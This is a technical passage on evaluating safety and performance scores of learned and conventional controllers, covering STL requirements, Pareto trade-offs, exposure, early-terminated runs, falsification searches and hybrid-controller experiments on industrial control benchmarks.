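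Recovery from a disturbance needs two time limits. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the requirement for a condition φ as

(not φ) until_[0,α] always_[0,β) φ

After a violation, φ must become true again within time α and then stay true for time β. The first part is scored as recoverability and the second, separately, as durability. Suppose one controller returns to its set speed in two seconds but drifts off again after five, while another takes four seconds and then holds the speed for a minute. The first controller scores higher on recoverability and the second on durability. Song and colleagues' benchmark also includes steady state and recovery among its five kinds of requirement.

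### Conflicts between performance scores

Improving one performance score often worsens another. *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* compared how quickly and accurately PID controllers and neural networks brought a small drone to a commanded rate of rotation. The specification allowed up to 10% overshoot during the first quarter-second and up to 5% error during the next quarter-second. The better PID controller never overshot, but it took an average of 0.41 s to get close to its target and met the 5% limit in about 0.5% of cases. The best network trained with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, took 0.08 s and met that limit in 99.5% of cases, but its largest overshoot per run averaged 6.2%. Only nine of about 5,000 trained networks met the whole specification.

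A conflict is unavoidable in some plants. In a non-minimum phase system, the output can first move the wrong way, as the front of a car does when the driver steers in reverse. Sarhadi notes that a faster response can make this initial movement larger.

The same measurement can be a performance score or a safety score, depending on the threshold. Mandrioli and colleagues give several example requirements for an aircraft's altitude. A plane that cruises at a constant altitude should stay within 10 m of it, and one that climbs to 10,000 m should not go above 10,020 m. A plane must also stay at least 1,000 m above the ground from three minutes after take-off until two minutes before landing. These requirements all limit the same signal, but leaving the 10 m band makes the flight imprecise, while dropping below 1,000 m could endanger the plane.

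The car's step response peaks at 31 m/s, a 10% overshoot, which the airliner's specification would barely allow. The MathWorks example with constraint enforcement sets a maximum speed of 30.5 m/s, so the same peak would be a violation there, with a margin of −0.5 m/s. Before comparing safety and performance scores, a tester has to decide which thresholds protect people and which describe good performance.

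### Return as a performance score

Reinforcement learning papers often use return, the sum of rewards over a run, as their main performance score. For example, *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each type of learned controller 50 times on a simulated industrial plant and recorded the return from one 200-step run after each training. Return is a sensible way to check whether training worked, but it is a poor measure of how well the machine does its job.

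A controller's return depends on how the reward is written as well as on how the machine behaves. MathWorks' cruise control reward gives the step response above a return of about −40, which includes a bonus of 1 for each of three samples near the reference. Raising the bonus to 10 would lift the return to about −13 with no change in how the car drove. Because each reward has its own scale, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) uses a separate metric to compare controllers trained with different rewards. The driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two networks of identical design, changing only the reward. The weight on collisions was 0.5 for one and 3 for the other, so the same drive with a crash could have quite different returns under the two rewards.

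A reward can also discard information. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) combines overshoot, settling time and steady-state error with weights of 5:4:3. It gives every overshoot above 30% the same score, so a controller that overshoots by 31% scores the same on that term as one that overshoots by 100%.

Many rewards already include safety penalties, so return cannot measure performance separately from safety. A change in return could come from either. At the extreme, *DriveMind* (2025) includes baselines whose rewards consist only of penalties, and reports that these cars barely moved, since standing still avoids every penalty.

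When a reward function does reward progress, its penalty for crashing may be too small. Knox and colleagues calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision for driving to score higher than staying parked under each of nine published reward functions. Even the strictest threshold allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. A controller could therefore raise its return by driving further, even if it crashed more.

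Comparing algorithms on the same reward can also be unfair. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained car behaved well. This favours whichever algorithm they used while adjusting the reward.

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) plots return during training but adds measures of the task itself, because return is hard to interpret. One is the farthest an underwater vehicle goes into a contaminated zone. The paper lists this with its task-oriented metrics, but it is a worst-margin safety score.

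### The Hertfordshire comparison

In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (University of Hertfordshire, 2026) trained controllers on one shared reward and then scored them with the engineers' measures. They tested four learning algorithms: DDPG; TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG; PPO, which limits how much each update can change the controller; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and uses it to plan ahead. The baseline was linear quadratic integral control (LQI), which calculates commands from a known model and uses the accumulated error to remove steady-state error. The reward was the negative of LQI's quadratic cost, with weights of 10 on the state and 1 on control effort for every plant.

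Besides tracking and effort, they measured two robustness margins. The gain margin is how much stronger the controller's reaction could become before the loop turned unstable, and the delay margin is how much extra delay the loop could tolerate. These margins are unrelated to STL robustness. The results for a simulated chemical reactor, a non-minimum phase system, were:

| Measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
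|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time (s) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overshoot (%) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 34.5 |
| Settling time (s) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Integrated squared error | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Time-weighted absolute error | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Control effort | 39.9 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Gain margin (dB) | 40.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
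| Delay margin (s) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

TD-MPC2 rose fastest but settled last because of its large overshoot. PPO had the lowest squared error, TD3 the lowest time-weighted error, and LQI the lowest effort and largest margins. All four learned controllers fell well short of the 6 dB gain margin that Sarhadi's earlier paper gives as a usual target.

On a second plant, two masses joined by a spring, the order changed. LQI was the quickest to rise and to settle (5.7 s) and had the lowest squared error, but it overshot by 11.2% and used more than twice the effort of any learned controller. TD3 overshot by only 0.3% and took 7.9 s to settle. On the third plant, a simulated underwater vehicle, TD3 had a squared error of 1.7 against LQI's 15.2. However, TD3's command varied over six times as much as LQI's, which seems inconsistent with the paper's recommendation of TD3 for smooth control.

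A harder test on the underwater vehicle combined rudder limits, dynamics missing from the model, a disturbance and sensor noise. LQI went into growing oscillations, while all four learned controllers stayed stable, though they overshot by 20 to 58% and took 18 to 25 seconds to settle. Agyei and colleagues attribute LQI's failure to windup, in which the controller keeps accumulating error while the rudder is at its limit and then overreacts. The LQI baseline lacked anti-windup, the standard remedy. In a similar test in Sarhadi's 2025 paper, a simple classical controller also became unstable, but with an anti-windup term it overshot by 1% and settled in 2.8 seconds, compared with 9% and 5.6 seconds for DDPG. LQI's failure is therefore weak evidence against classical control in general.

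The fourth plant was a real 27-gram quadrotor, and every controller flew it successfully through a series of height changes. LQI had the smallest overshoot in simulation (17%) and the largest on the real drone (30%), while TD3's overshoot fell from 37.5% to 21.7%. The learned controllers' rise times at least doubled, to 0.6–0.8 s, compared with 0.3 s for LQI.

Agyei and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best on every criterion, and that on standard tasks learning does not significantly outperform simple feedback with an integral term. The setup affects both sides of the comparison, because they did not tune LQI's weights for each plant and they reported the best of five trained versions of each learned controller, selected by return. On the underwater vehicle, for example, TD3 overshot by 8.6% in the main results but by 11.1% on average across the five versions.

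They also acknowledge that the evaluation does not address safety. They did count how often each controller became unstable while learning to steer the underwater vehicle, from about 106 times for DDPG to 3,972 for TD-MPC2. But they set no safety limit on the reactor's output, so TD-MPC2's 34.5% overshoot there counts only as a performance result.

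## Why can one run improve one score and worsen the other?

Changing a controller usually changes both its safety score and its performance score, and the two can move in opposite directions. Sometimes the physics of the plant makes this unavoidable. In other cases, the conflict comes from the choice of metric, the length of the run or the unit of comparison, and scoring the same recordings differently would remove it.

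### Three controllers behind the same car

In the cruise control example, suppose the lead car drives at a steady 25 m/s, the driver of the following car has chosen 30 m/s, the cars start 80 m apart and the run lasts ten seconds. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the following car can change speed instantly. The MathWorks formula requires a gap of 45 m at 25 m/s and 52 m at 30 m/s.

- Controller A drives at 25 m/s throughout. The gap stays at 80 m, which is 35 m more than it needs.
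- Controller B drives at 30 m/s throughout. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so it reaches 52 m after 5.6 seconds and 30 m at the end.
- Controller C drives at 30 m/s for 5.6 seconds, until the gap is exactly 52 m, and then drops to 25 m/s. The required gap falls to 45 m, which leaves 7 m to spare.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with a sufficient gap | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Worst margin | +35 m | −22 m | 0 m |
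| Time at the set speed | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Distance covered | 250 m | 300 m | 278 m |

B spends more time at the set speed and covers more ground, but C is better on both safety scores. The conflict between performance and safety therefore remains whichever safety score a tester uses.

Whether A and C show a conflict between safety and performance depends on the safety metric. Both controllers keep a sufficient gap 100% of the time, so by that measure C's performance is 56 percentage points higher than A's with no loss of safety. If safety means the worst margin, however, C is less safe, because its worst margin is 35 m smaller. Only the worst margin reflects distance beyond the required gap. Whether that extra distance matters depends on what the lead car might do next, though it does nothing in this run.

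### Domination and the trade-off frontier

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the standard definition for comparing controllers on several scores at once. Write s_i(π) for controller π's value on score i, with higher values better. Then π dominates π′ if

s_i(π) ≥ s_i(π′) for every score i, and s_i(π) > s_i(π′) for at least one.

The trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto front, is the set of controllers that no other available controller dominates. If the two scores are share of time safe and time at the set speed, C dominates A, so the frontier consists of B and C. If worst margin replaces share of time safe, all three controllers are on the frontier.

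B and C belong to a family of controllers that drive at 30 m/s for a while and then drop to 25 m/s. Varying the moment of the switch shows how differently the two safety scores behave:

| Seconds at 30 m/s | Time at the set speed | Time with a sufficient gap | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 100% | +18 m |
| 5.6 (C) | 56% | 100% | 0 m |
| 7 | 70% | 86% | −7 m |
| 8 | 80% | 56% | −12 m |
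| 10 (B) | 100% | 56% | −22 m |

When safety is measured by worst margin, each extra second at the set speed reduces the margin by 5 m, and all five controllers are on the frontier. The first 5.6 seconds at that speed don't reduce the share of time safe. After seven seconds the gap is below 45 m, so dropping to 25 m/s no longer restores a sufficient gap. A car that slows after eight seconds is therefore unsafe for as long as one that never slows, and B dominates it. An engineer who relied on share of time safe would conclude that a car already too close may as well keep going at 30 m/s.

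A trade-off is unavoidable only on the frontier. Suppose a speedometer fault makes the car hold 32 m/s instead of 30. The car then has a sufficient gap for only 36% of the run, its worst margin is −44.8 m, and it is never at the set speed. Repairing the fault gives B, which is better on all three scores. A poor controller can therefore improve in both safety and performance, and the two may conflict only after the easy improvements have been made.

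Whether C is on the frontier also depends on which controllers count as "available" in the definition. C is on the frontier if the car must stay between 25 and 30 m/s. If the car may go slower, a controller can drive at 20 m/s for the first 2.2 seconds, which opens the gap to 91 m, and then at 30 m/s for the remaining 7.8 seconds, which closes it to exactly 52 m. This controller always has a sufficient gap, matches C's worst margin and is at the set speed for 78% of the run, so it dominates C. Few drivers would call this an improvement, since the car covers the same 278 m as C with the same average speed error of 2.2 m/s. It scores better only because the metric treats every speed below 30 m/s as equally bad.

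The frontier also depends on the test input. If the cars started 102 m apart instead of 80 m, B would finish the run with a gap of exactly 52 m. It would then score 100% for both safety and time at the set speed, and the conflict with C would disappear. A test that never brings the car close to its limits can't reveal a trade-off that appears in heavier traffic.

*Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design* (Barratt and Boyd, 1989) lists fast response, small overshoot, modest demands on the actuators and robustness among the qualities that a designer has to balance. Analytic methods can find the exact form of these trade-offs only in a few very special cases, which real plants rarely fit. For a learned controller, engineers usually have to trace a frontier by experiment, varying one setting and measuring both scores at each value.

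*SafeMind* (2026) does this for a controller of four-legged robots. Its setting κ determines how cautiously the controller treats risk:

| κ | Safety violation rate | Tracking error | Energy (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82% | 2.4 cm | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.93% | 2.7 cm | 0.95 |
| 3.0 | 0.58% | 2.9 cm | 0.96 |
| 5.0 | 0.41% | 3.3 cm | 1.04 |

None of the four settings dominates another, but as κ rises, the same reduction in violations adds more tracking error. Raising κ from 0.5 to 1.5 removes 0.89 percentage points of violations and adds 0.3 cm of error, while raising it from 3 to 5 removes only 0.17 points and adds 0.4 cm. The paper calls the bend around κ = 3 a "knee" and recommends operating near it. Neighbouring settings differ by 0.2 to 0.4 cm in tracking error, and each error is uncertain by ±0.2 cm, so the smallest difference, between 1.5 and 3, could be due to chance.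 The violation rates have no reported margin of error. The table also covers only one controller design, so a better design might dominate all four settings.

### Limited actuators

Controller C could wait until the last moment to slow down because its speed changed instantly. A real car takes time to brake, so it must give up some performance before the danger arrives.

Suppose the car can brake at only 1 m/s², perhaps on an icy road. If it starts braking at 5.6 seconds, as C did, the gap keeps closing while it slows. The margin falls to −6.5 m and is still negative when the run ends, so the car is safe only 56% of the time. To avoid any violation, it must start braking at 4.3 seconds, which cuts its time at the set speed from 56% to 43%. With the 3 m/s² that the MathWorks model allows, it would need to brake only about 0.02 seconds earlier than C. Weaker brakes move the frontier by removing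 some combinations of scores that a car with stronger brakes could achieve.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) builds this effect into a cruise controller. At each instant, the controller solves a small optimisation problem with two conditions on the force at the wheels. The first maintains a sufficient gap to the car ahead and can't be relaxed. The second moves the car towards its set speed, but the controller can relax it by an amount δ, with a penalty. When the car can't meet both conditions, the controller relaxes the speed condition. Without δ, the problem would have no solution at such moments, and the controller would have no command to issue.

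In simulation, the car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a lead car doing 10 m/s. Its set speed was 22 m/s, and its required gap was 1.8 seconds of travel. With unlimited force, it kept the gap but accelerated and braked harder than passengers would find comfortable. The second version limited acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². It took longer to reach 22 m/s and began braking earlier, but it also kept the gap throughout.

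The study used two calculations of how much following distance the car needs with its limited brakes. The simpler calculation overestimated this distance, so the car stayed farther back than it did with the more exact one. Part of the following distance therefore came from the approximation, and engineers could eliminate that part without improving the brakes. Both calculations assume a limit on how hard the lead car can brake, and the guarantee of a sufficient gap depends on that assumption.

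### Exposure

A controller that does more also meets more hazards. Suppose another car cuts in once every 2 km, and two controllers each commit a safety violation in one out of ten cut-ins. In an hour of testing, the slower controller covers 20 km, meets ten cut-ins and commits one violation. The faster one covers 60 km, meets 30 cut-ins and commits three. A report that lists distance and violations per hour shows the faster controller as better on performance and worse on safety, even though both handle cut-ins equally well.

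Exposure here means the number of situations in which a violation could have occurred. Dividing violations by exposure gives both controllers the same rate, one violation per ten cut-ins. The hourly count is still useful for estimating how many violations to expect in a day's operation, but it depends on how often the car meets such situations as well as how well it handles them. A fault that keeps a car from setting off would lower the hourly count without making the car any better at avoiding danger.

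Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes limit their exposure to collisions by refusing to drive when one seems likely enough, as in severe weather. To compare reward functions with human drivers, they use kilometres per collision, which puts drivers who cover very different distances on the same scale.

Exposure can also depend on the controller's earlier choices. A keeps a gap of 80 m, so almost nothing the lead car does within ten seconds could cause a collision. B receives the same input but is 35 m behind the lead car after nine seconds, so a sudden stop would be far more dangerous. Dividing B's violations by its number of close encounters would hide that B caused those encounters. Exposure should therefore count external hazards, such as cut-ins, and not those the controller creates.

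### Runs that end early

Many simulations stop when the machine crashes, falls over or leaves the permitted area. Stopping early reduces every total that grows with time, including total violations.

Suppose the cruise control run should last 60 seconds. B hits the lead car after 16 seconds, and the simulation stops. The comparison is with a car that slows to 25 m/s after eight seconds and then follows 5 m too close for the rest of the minute:

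| Score | B (crashes) | Slows after 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe time | 10.4 s | 54.4 s |
| Share of recorded time unsafe | 65% | 91% |
| Worst margin | −52 m | −12 m |
| Distance covered | 480 m | 1,540 m |

B is the only controller that crashed, but its lower total unsafe time makes it look safer, though less productive. Dividing by the recorded time doesn't fix this, because B drove safely for its first 5.6 seconds and the crash cut off most of the unsafe time that would have followed. Comparing the worst margins correctly ranks B as less safe. A tester could also report collisions separately and count the missing 44 seconds as unsafe, which would give both cars 54.4 seconds of unsafe time.

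In reinforcement learning, cost is the sum of safety penalties over a run, so ending a run early can lower its cost. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained controllers for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, whose runs could end early. During the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost per run than the algorithm SAC-LB, but its runs were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues therefore measured the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the run. Averaged over the worst tenth of cases, this share was 0.85 for TRPO-Lag and 0.76 for SAC-LB, so TRPO-Lag did worse on this measure.

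The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems because the method takes the worst run from each batch, and TRPO-Lag collected ten runs per batch while SAC-LB collected one. TRPO-Lag's larger batches tend to raise its figure. In the last third of training, TRPO-Lag scored 0.24 and SAC-LB 0.90, so the order had changed back. The warning about cost totals still holds, and Eckel and colleagues add that a controller might learn to end its runs early to keep the cost low. Driving benchmarks can create a similar incentive to stop on purpose.

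A stopping rule can even determine the reported score directly. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning research, includes methods that end a run once its cost exceeds a limit. With the limit at 25, the reported average cost for some of these methods is exactly 25.00. Readers can infer little from such a figure about how unsafe the controller would have been if the run had continued.

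### Per run, per second or per metre

Even when every run finishes, testers have to choose a unit of comparison. Suppose two controllers drive the same 3 km route. The slow one travels at 15 m/s, takes 200 seconds and spends 10 of them too close to other cars. The fast one travels at 30 m/s, takes 100 seconds and spends 8 of them too close.

| Unsafe time | Slow | Fast | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
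| Per run | 10 s | 8 s | Fast |
| Per second of driving | 5% | 8% | Slow |
| Per kilometre | 3.3 s | 2.7 s | Fast |

Measured per run or per kilometre, the fast controller is both safer and quicker than the slow one. Measured per second, the same recordings show that it is quicker but less safe. If every run lasted 200 seconds instead of covering 3 km, the fast car would drive 6 km and might be too close for 16 seconds. The slow car would then be safer per run as well. Because the per-run result depends on whether runs end after a set time or a set distance, a report needs to state which was used.

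*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses the rate per step, which is the number of unsafe steps divided by the length of the run. This makes runs of different lengths comparable, but a controller can lower its rate by waiting somewhere safe, because each idle step lengthens the run without adding a violation. Waiting there doesn't change a rate per kilometre, because it adds neither distance nor violations.

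The best unit depends on what the machine is for. Someone who has to make a particular journey cares about the risk per journey or per kilometre. A chemical reactor that runs around the clock covers no distance, so a rate per hour makes more sense.

### Two limits on one signal

When a safety requirement and a performance requirement limit the same signal, some combinations of scores may be impossible. Xie and colleagues studied an engine's fuel controller and scored it on μ, the relative deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio from its ideal value. A time step counted as safe if μ was at most 0.02 and as performing well if μ was at most 0.016. Any value that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so every well-performing time step is also safe, and the controller's share of well-performing time can't exceed its share of safe time.

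They also used nested limits for a chemical reactor, allowing an error of up to 0.3 for safety and 0.24 for performance. In cruise control, by contrast, the safety requirement limits the gap and the performance requirement limits the speed. A car can be at exactly the right speed and much too close, as B is for the last 4.4 seconds of its run. Xie and colleagues' safety monitor raised one score and lowered the other only in cruise control.

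Even with nested limits, one controller can score better on performance and worse on safety than another. Suppose one fuel controller holds μ at 0.018 throughout the run, so it is safe 100% of the time and performs well 0% of the time. Another holds μ at 0.010 for nine-tenths of the run, but μ jumps to 0.03 for the rest, so it scores 90% on both. Neither controller ever performs well while unsafe, but switching from the first to the second still improves performance and worsens safety, because the second is more accurate most of the time and less accurate at its worst.

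The time windows have to match as well. In eight of the nine systems in Song and colleagues' benchmark, the steady-state requirement sets a tighter limit than the hard safety requirement on the same signal. For the chemical reactor, safety means that the error never exceeds 0.5 between the 25th and 30th seconds. The steady-state requirement is that at some point in this period the error drops to 0.4 or less and stays there for four seconds:

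- Safety: always_[25,30] (|error| ≤ 0.5)
- Steady state: eventually_[25,30] always_[0,4] (|error| ≤ 0.4)

A run whose error is 0.6 at 25.5 seconds and 0.1 from the 26th second onwards meets the steady-state requirement but fails the safety requirement. Any error within the tighter steady-state limit is safe, but that limit needn't hold at every moment the safety requirement covers. To guarantee that a run with good performance is also safe, the performance requirement must apply the tighter limit throughout the period the safety requirement covers.

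If the safety limit is the tighter one, meeting it guarantees meeting the performance limit too. For instance, a reactor that must stay within 0.2 of its target to be safe, and within 0.3 to make an acceptable product, can't be safe and fail on quality at the same moment. Engineers can work out which combinations of results are possible by checking for nested limits before running any tests. A recording that shows an impossible combination then points to a mistake in the scoring.

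### Comparing controllers and watching them train

The comparison of A, B and C was fair because all three followed the same lead car from the same starting gap for the same ten seconds. Song and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 100 random input signals for each system. When the inputs are identical and each controller stays fixed, any difference in scores comes from the controllers or from randomness in the simulation.

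Reinforcement learning papers often instead plot return and cost as a single controller trains. The controller changes from one point on the curves to the next and tries unfamiliar actions as it learns. Early in training it is usually far below the frontier, so return can rise while cost falls. Later, both may rise. The curves show the path one algorithm took, and a different algorithm might have reached the same return at a lower cost.

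Safety during training can also differ from the safety of the finished controller. Eckel and colleagues built a simple task in which a point moves towards the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden zone. On one version of the task, they compared two algorithms that learn under a cost limit of 5 per run:

| | CPO | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training steps that were unsafe | 12% | 20% |
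| Average cost per run after training | 6.98 | 3.32 |

CPO was safer during training, but SAC-Lag produced the safer controller, and only SAC-Lag ended up within the limit. These results are averages over three training runs per algorithm, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The choice between them depends partly on where training takes place, because an unsafe step may cause damage on a real machine but harms nobody in a simulator.

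*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) combines the two training curves into one by plotting the highest reward so far against the total cost so far. This shows how much unsafe experience an algorithm needed to reach a given level of performance. Neither quantity can decrease, so the plot can look like a trade-off frontier even when each new version of the controller improves on both measures. For example, if three successive versions get rewards of 10, 20 and 30 at costs of 50, 30 and 10, the line of total cost and highest reward still rises through (50, 10), (80, 20) and (90, 30).

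A cleaner method is to pause training at regular intervals and test the current controller. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates cost from separate evaluation runs at each training episode. It defines learning as safe only if every controller the algorithm selects for use during training, including the final one, keeps its expected cost within the limit. The evaluation runs give each version a safety score and a performance score. If all versions face the same inputs, engineers can compare them in the same way as A, B and C and see whether a later version dominates an earlier one or performs better but is less safe.

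## What have experiments on industrial control models found?

The conflicts described so far came mostly from invented controllers that follow simple rules. To see how trained networks behave, Song and colleagues built the first public benchmark of industrial control models with learned controllers. Other researchers have since used several of the same models to test ways of making networks safer. Some of these methods greatly improve safety. How much they reduce performance is harder to establish, because the reduction depends on which controller takes over and several of the studies barely measure it.

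### Nine models and five kinds of requirement

The benchmark's nine models run in Simulink, and each came with a conventional controller. MPC controls five: adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. Variants of PID control the other four: an engine's fuel supply, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Song and colleagues trained networks to replace these controllers, using the deep reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG, TD3, PPO, SAC and A2C. They tried many network settings and reward functions and kept the best results, but used the conventional controllers as supplied, so the comparison may favour the networks.

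They sorted the requirements in each model's documentation into five classes. For cruise control, with runs of 50 seconds, these are:

| Class | Formula | Condition φ | Score over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | always_[0,50] φ | gap at least d_safe | share of runs that satisfy the formula |
| Soft safety | always_[0,50] φ | speed at most v_set | average and maximum error during violations |
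| Steady state | eventually_[0,50] always_[0,40] φ | gap at least d_safe + 0.2 m | share of time steps that meet the condition |
| Resilience | always_[0,50] (if not φ, then eventually_[0,1] φ) | gap at least d_safe + 0.2 m | share of departures followed by recovery in time |
| Liveness | eventually_[0,50] φ | speed at least 1 m/s | share of runs that satisfy the formula |

The scores don't always match the formulas. The steady-state formula requires 40 uninterrupted seconds with a sufficient gap, but the score counts individual time steps with a sufficient gap. If the gap dipped briefly every ten seconds, a car could score 95% without ever satisfying the formula.

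The class names also do not reliably separate safety from performance. In the reactor, "soft safety" requires an error of exactly zero, so its score measures tracking performance. In cruise control, "soft safety" only penalises driving too fast. A car driving at 1 m/s behind faster traffic would break none of the five requirements. The cruise control benchmark therefore does not score how well the car holds its set speed, which is half of the controller's job.

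### Results on random inputs

Song and colleagues ran every controller on 100 random input signals per model. The conventional controllers did about as well as the learned ones or better on hard safety in seven of the nine models. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, where PID control made the output oscillate and briefly overshoot its limit, while the networks kept it steady. The networks did worse than the conventional controllers on the wind turbine and on parking. Every model had at least one controller that never broke the hard safety requirement.

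On soft safety, the networks did well on average error in seven models and the conventional controllers in five. The choice of error measure can change which controller looks safer. For the reactor, the MPC controller had a smaller average error than the TD3 network but larger peak errors.

Safety and resilience conflicted most clearly in automatic parking. The DDPG network recovered well from disturbances, while the conventional controller and the TD3 network recovered poorly. But the DDPG network violated the hard safety requirement, so Song and colleagues did not consider it reliable. Hard safety requires the parking error to stay within 1 at all times, while resilience requires an error above 0.5 to come back down within a second. For example, a car whose error jumps to 1.2 and returns to 0.4 half a second later fails on safety but counts as a recovery.

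Song and colleagues suggest that networks struggle when they have to balance several requirements or issue several commands at once, because a reward that emphasises one requirement can overshadow the others. Readers can rank the controllers from the charts of these results, but can't get the exact differences between them.

### Searching for violations

Falsification deliberately searches for a rare failure that a hundred random inputs can easily miss. The search algorithm simulates a few random inputs, calculates the robustness of each run, and proposes new inputs that should lower the robustness. It stops when the robustness becomes negative or it uses up its budget.

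Song and colleagues allowed 300 simulations per attempt and made 30 attempts with each of four algorithms. On four of the models, both kinds of controller had done well on hard safety in the random runs. For these, the most successful algorithm found a violation in the following number of attempts out of 30:

| Model | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
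| Lane keeping | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30, SAC 30 |
| Fuel control | 11 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |

Good results on random inputs were therefore a poor guide to how a controller would perform when a search looked for inputs that made it fail. Some of the lane-keeping and fuel networks failed after only five to seven simulations on average. Neither kind of controller was consistently harder to break. In the reactor, the search found failures in MPC every time and never in the networks. In the two other models that included a PPO network, the result was either the opposite or a tie.

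A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety, because each of the four algorithms missed violations that another one found. The SOAR algorithm found violations 11 times in the conventional fuel controller and never in the PPO fuel network, while Nelder–Mead found them 30 times in the PPO network and never in the conventional controller. The wind turbine results are harder to explain. The networks had done worse than the conventional controller on hard safety in the random runs, yet none of the four algorithms found a violation in them, and Nelder–Mead found one in the conventional controller in all 30 attempts.

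Search algorithms of this kind can get stuck where every small change to the input raises the robustness, even though a very different input would cause a violation. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues guide the search with a simplified model of the system. To build it, they simulate 20,000 runs, divide the plant's possible states into cells, and record how often each cell leads to another. They mark a cell unsafe if it contains a state that breaks the requirement. They then start detailed searches from inputs that, according to the simplified model, are likely to lead to an unsafe cell.

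This method, part of the Mosaic framework, did best on 13 of 16 combinations of controller and requirement. For a cruise control network called DNN1, it found a violation in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with five for random inputs and none for Breach, an established tool. A guided search can also do worse than random inputs. On a DDPG reactor network, Breach found a violation in only 18 of 30 attempts, while random inputs found one in all 30.

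The reactor results also depend heavily on the error limit. Song and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 and never got their DDPG network to exceed it. Xie and colleagues set it at 0.35 over a shorter period, and random inputs alone made their network exceed it every time. The two networks may also have differed, so the limit may not fully explain the gap.

Falsification tests only the requirement it is given. In these experiments, that was almost always a safety requirement, so a controller could make violations hard to find by being slow and cautious. Finding few violations is a good result only if another test shows that the controller also does its job.

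### Mixing two controllers

Since each kind of controller had its own strengths, Song and colleagues tried combining them. One hybrid followed a switching rule written for the model, for example giving control to whichever controller recovered better when the error grew large, and to the more accurate one otherwise. Another averaged the two controllers' commands. Two more picked a controller at random, either every tenth of a second or every second. They then repeated the falsification tests. The table again gives the best algorithm's successes out of 30:

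| Controller | Cruise | Fuel | Reactor | Water tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 16 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| Switching rule | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Average of commands | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random, every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, every 1 s | 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Most hybrids were harder to make fail than the conventional controller. Random switching every second was dangerous in the fuel and reactor models, which Song and colleagues attribute to inconsistent control. Switching every tenth of a second did not cause this problem, probably because the plant cannot respond to each command separately and instead responds to roughly their average.

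They recommend the switching rule because it gave the best overall results across their metrics in most cases. However, it was not the safest hybrid under falsification, and in cruise control it was the easiest to break. In the reactor, the search never broke the hybrids' TD3 network when that network ran alone, but adding MPC under the switching rule made the system less resistant. A second controller therefore adds safety only if it takes over in situations that it handles better.

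### Handing over when danger is near

Xie and colleagues apply that idea during operation. Every five seconds, their monitor locates the plant's current state in the simplified model and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps. If the chance exceeds 80%, a conventional controller takes over. If the steps last a tenth of a second, as in the MathWorks cruise control model, the monitor predicts only one second ahead and can miss a danger that develops between checks.

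They tested nine networks on 100 random inputs each and measured the percentage of time steps that met a safety condition and the percentage that met a performance condition. Each cell shows the score without and then with the monitor:

| Learned controller | Safety (%) | Performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, DDPG | 98.8 → 98.8 | 29.3 → 31.3 |
| Cruise, SAC | 93.0 → 95.6 | 93.9 → 94.4 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 85.4 → 92.4 | 94.2 → 96.1 |
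| Cruise, DNN1 | 51.1 → 97.5 | 91.0 → 63.6 |
| Cruise, DNN2 | 53.1 → 97.3 | 81.6 → 69.2 |
| Fuel, DNN1 | 84.5 → 75.9 | 77.0 → 66.6 |
| Fuel, DNN2 | 78.6 → 70.0 | 69.0 → 60.4 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 83.6 → 100 | 69.9 → 100 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 100 → 100 | 96.4 → 100 |

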